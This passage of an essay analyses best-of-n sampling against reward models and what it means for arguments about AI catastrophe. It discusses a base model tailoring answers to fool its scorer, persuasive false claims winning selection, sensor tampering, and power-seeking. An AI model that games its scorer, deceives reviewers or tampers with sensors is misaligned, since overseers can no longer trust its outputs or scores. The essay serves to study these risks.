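The argument for a difference of degree starts from the fact that, without truncation, best-of-n selects the highest-scoring string of all if n is large enough. Defenders of sampling can answer that nobody will ever draw that many samples. Starling's near-random winner would take about 10^582 draws from Llama. A developer who could draw a billion samples today, and whose capacity doubled every six months, would need about 950 years to reach that number.

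For independent sampling, then, the number of samples needed to find the string does amount to a difference in kind. An engineer can treat drawing it as impossible, just as nobody designs a room for the chance that all the air molecules gather in one corner. But the difficulty depends on the search method, and Kwa and colleagues' token search found the same string in eight hours. The protection disappears as soon as a developer switches to a more efficient method or an AI can run such a search itself.

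Measurements of best-of-n suggest that systems that maximize won't generally outcompete safer designs. Past the peak that Gao and colleagues found, a competitor who selects from more samples uses more compute and gets worse answers. Grace makes a similar economic argument about agents, that if strong maximizers tend to do damage their users didn't ask for, users have a reason to prefer systems that achieve most of what they want with less damage. She adds that the market would probably still favor more maximizing than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people.

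Competition would be more dangerous with a very good scorer. When a program can check a proof exactly, searching harder doesn't risk accepting an invalid proof, so developers will want the most efficient search available. They may then use the same search on problems with a worse scorer.

### When the sampler can write for the scorer

All the guarantees for best-of-n compare the winner with the base model. If one answer in 10,000 contains a false but persuasive claim that always wins, best-of-16 returns such an answer 0.16% of the time. If a later base model writes such claims in one answer out of ten, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time, with the same reward model and number of samples. The protection therefore depends on the base model having no particular tendency to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

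A more capable base model could lose this property in two ways. It might become good at persuasion because persuasive writing is common in its training data, and some of what persuades people is misleading. Or it might recognize that its answers are being scored and tailor them to the scoring. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) and the computing power available for finding an exploit among the conditions that make exploitation more likely.

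In the second case, the base model searches before the first sample appears. One sample may be enough, so limiting n gives no protection, and a check for improbable text would find nothing unusual because the base model assigns high probability to its own text. Commenters on Millidge's post point out that this is also the weak point in Millidge's argument. Almost any behavior, including deliberate deception, can be described as a distribution, and sampling faithfully from a distribution is only as safe as the behavior it describes.

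None of the best-of-n experiments tested a base model whose output was already tailored to the scorer. With such a model, quality would presumably start to decline at a much smaller n. This would weaken the case for sampling at small n, where it is otherwise strongest.

### Failures that people notice

Gibberish is the more dramatic failure, but it rarely fools a reader. Suppose 1% of answers are gibberish and readers catch 999 out of 1,000, while another 1% are fluent failures and readers catch half. Readers then miss 500 fluent failures for every piece of gibberish they miss. To find the mistake in the laundry solution, for example, a reader has to redo the problem. Fluent failures are also hard to catch automatically, because a penalty for improbable text doesn't remove a wrong answer written in ordinary English.

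Noticing a failure also lets people correct its cause. A developer whose chatbot starts producing scraps of code knows the reward model has stopped working and can retrain it. If the chatbot instead becomes slightly more confident and slightly less accurate, its scores go up, and the developer may mistake this for progress. Jenner and Treutlein consider this kind of situation important for catastrophic risk in general. They expect that people won't knowingly build AI that leads to terrible outcomes, but they may not notice outcomes getting worse, or methods that worked well may suddenly fail with more capable systems.

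There are two reasons to doubt that fluent failure is always worse than gibberish. First, people never read much of what a reward model scores. During reinforcement learning, the scores go straight into the next update, so thousands of nonsensical answers can shape the model before anyone looks at one. A program that passes text between AI systems may not detect nonsense either. Second, fluent failures from a small best-of-n run stay close to what the base model already does, and the average harm per reply is at most n times the base model's. The harm from a string far outside that range has no such limit, especially if another system acts on it. Fluent failure is still more dangerous for a person who asks a question and reads the reply, and best-of-n makes it more common as n grows.

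### How much selection the catastrophe arguments need

Grace observes that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system with goals falls short of it. An argument for catastrophe that required exact maximization would therefore not apply to any system that could be built. The claim that every scorer can be fooled by some inputs comes closest to requiring this, since it is most convincing when the search covers all possible plans. For a weaker search, the claim needs the added assumption that the AI is capable enough to work out where its scorer goes wrong.

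Yudkowsky's smiley-face example requires strong selection but not the exact maximum. A system that produced a tenth of the greatest possible number of faces would make each about twice as wide, which is still microscopic and no better for people. *Edge instantiation* requires that some stage of the AI's reasoning ranks solutions and picks one from very near the top, and that the AI can consider plans far outside anything people do. Best-of-n with a model of ordinary human plans would almost never produce such a plan, so this argument depends on the difference between sampling and open-ended search.

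The argument that AI systems would seek power depends on how consistently they pursue a goal. A system that maximizes has a reason to acquire any resource that would help. Grace instead imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Jenner and Treutlein agree that easy tasks like driving a car don't require anything more dangerous. But if people ask for something that all of humanity has failed to achieve, they argue, a system that reliably delivers it must find new and strange ways to do so, almost by definition. So the disagreement is about how difficult the tasks will be. The argument doesn't apply to a sampler that stays close to human behavior, to the extent that the sampler can't do the hardest tasks.

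Best-of-n sampling may need only a modest n to select sensor tampering, if the AI's ordinary proposals sometimes include tampering and it earns the top score.

The argument that assumes the least is about gradual decline, in which AI systems keep improving the measures people watch while the things those measures stand for get worse. It requires only that people keep optimizing a proxy after quality has peaked, not that a system seek power or find an extreme plan. Best-of-n has produced that pattern with a few hundred samples, and with fewer when the reward model was poor. However, those experiments scored separate answers to separate questions, and a society could still notice a decline through measures that nobody was optimizing.
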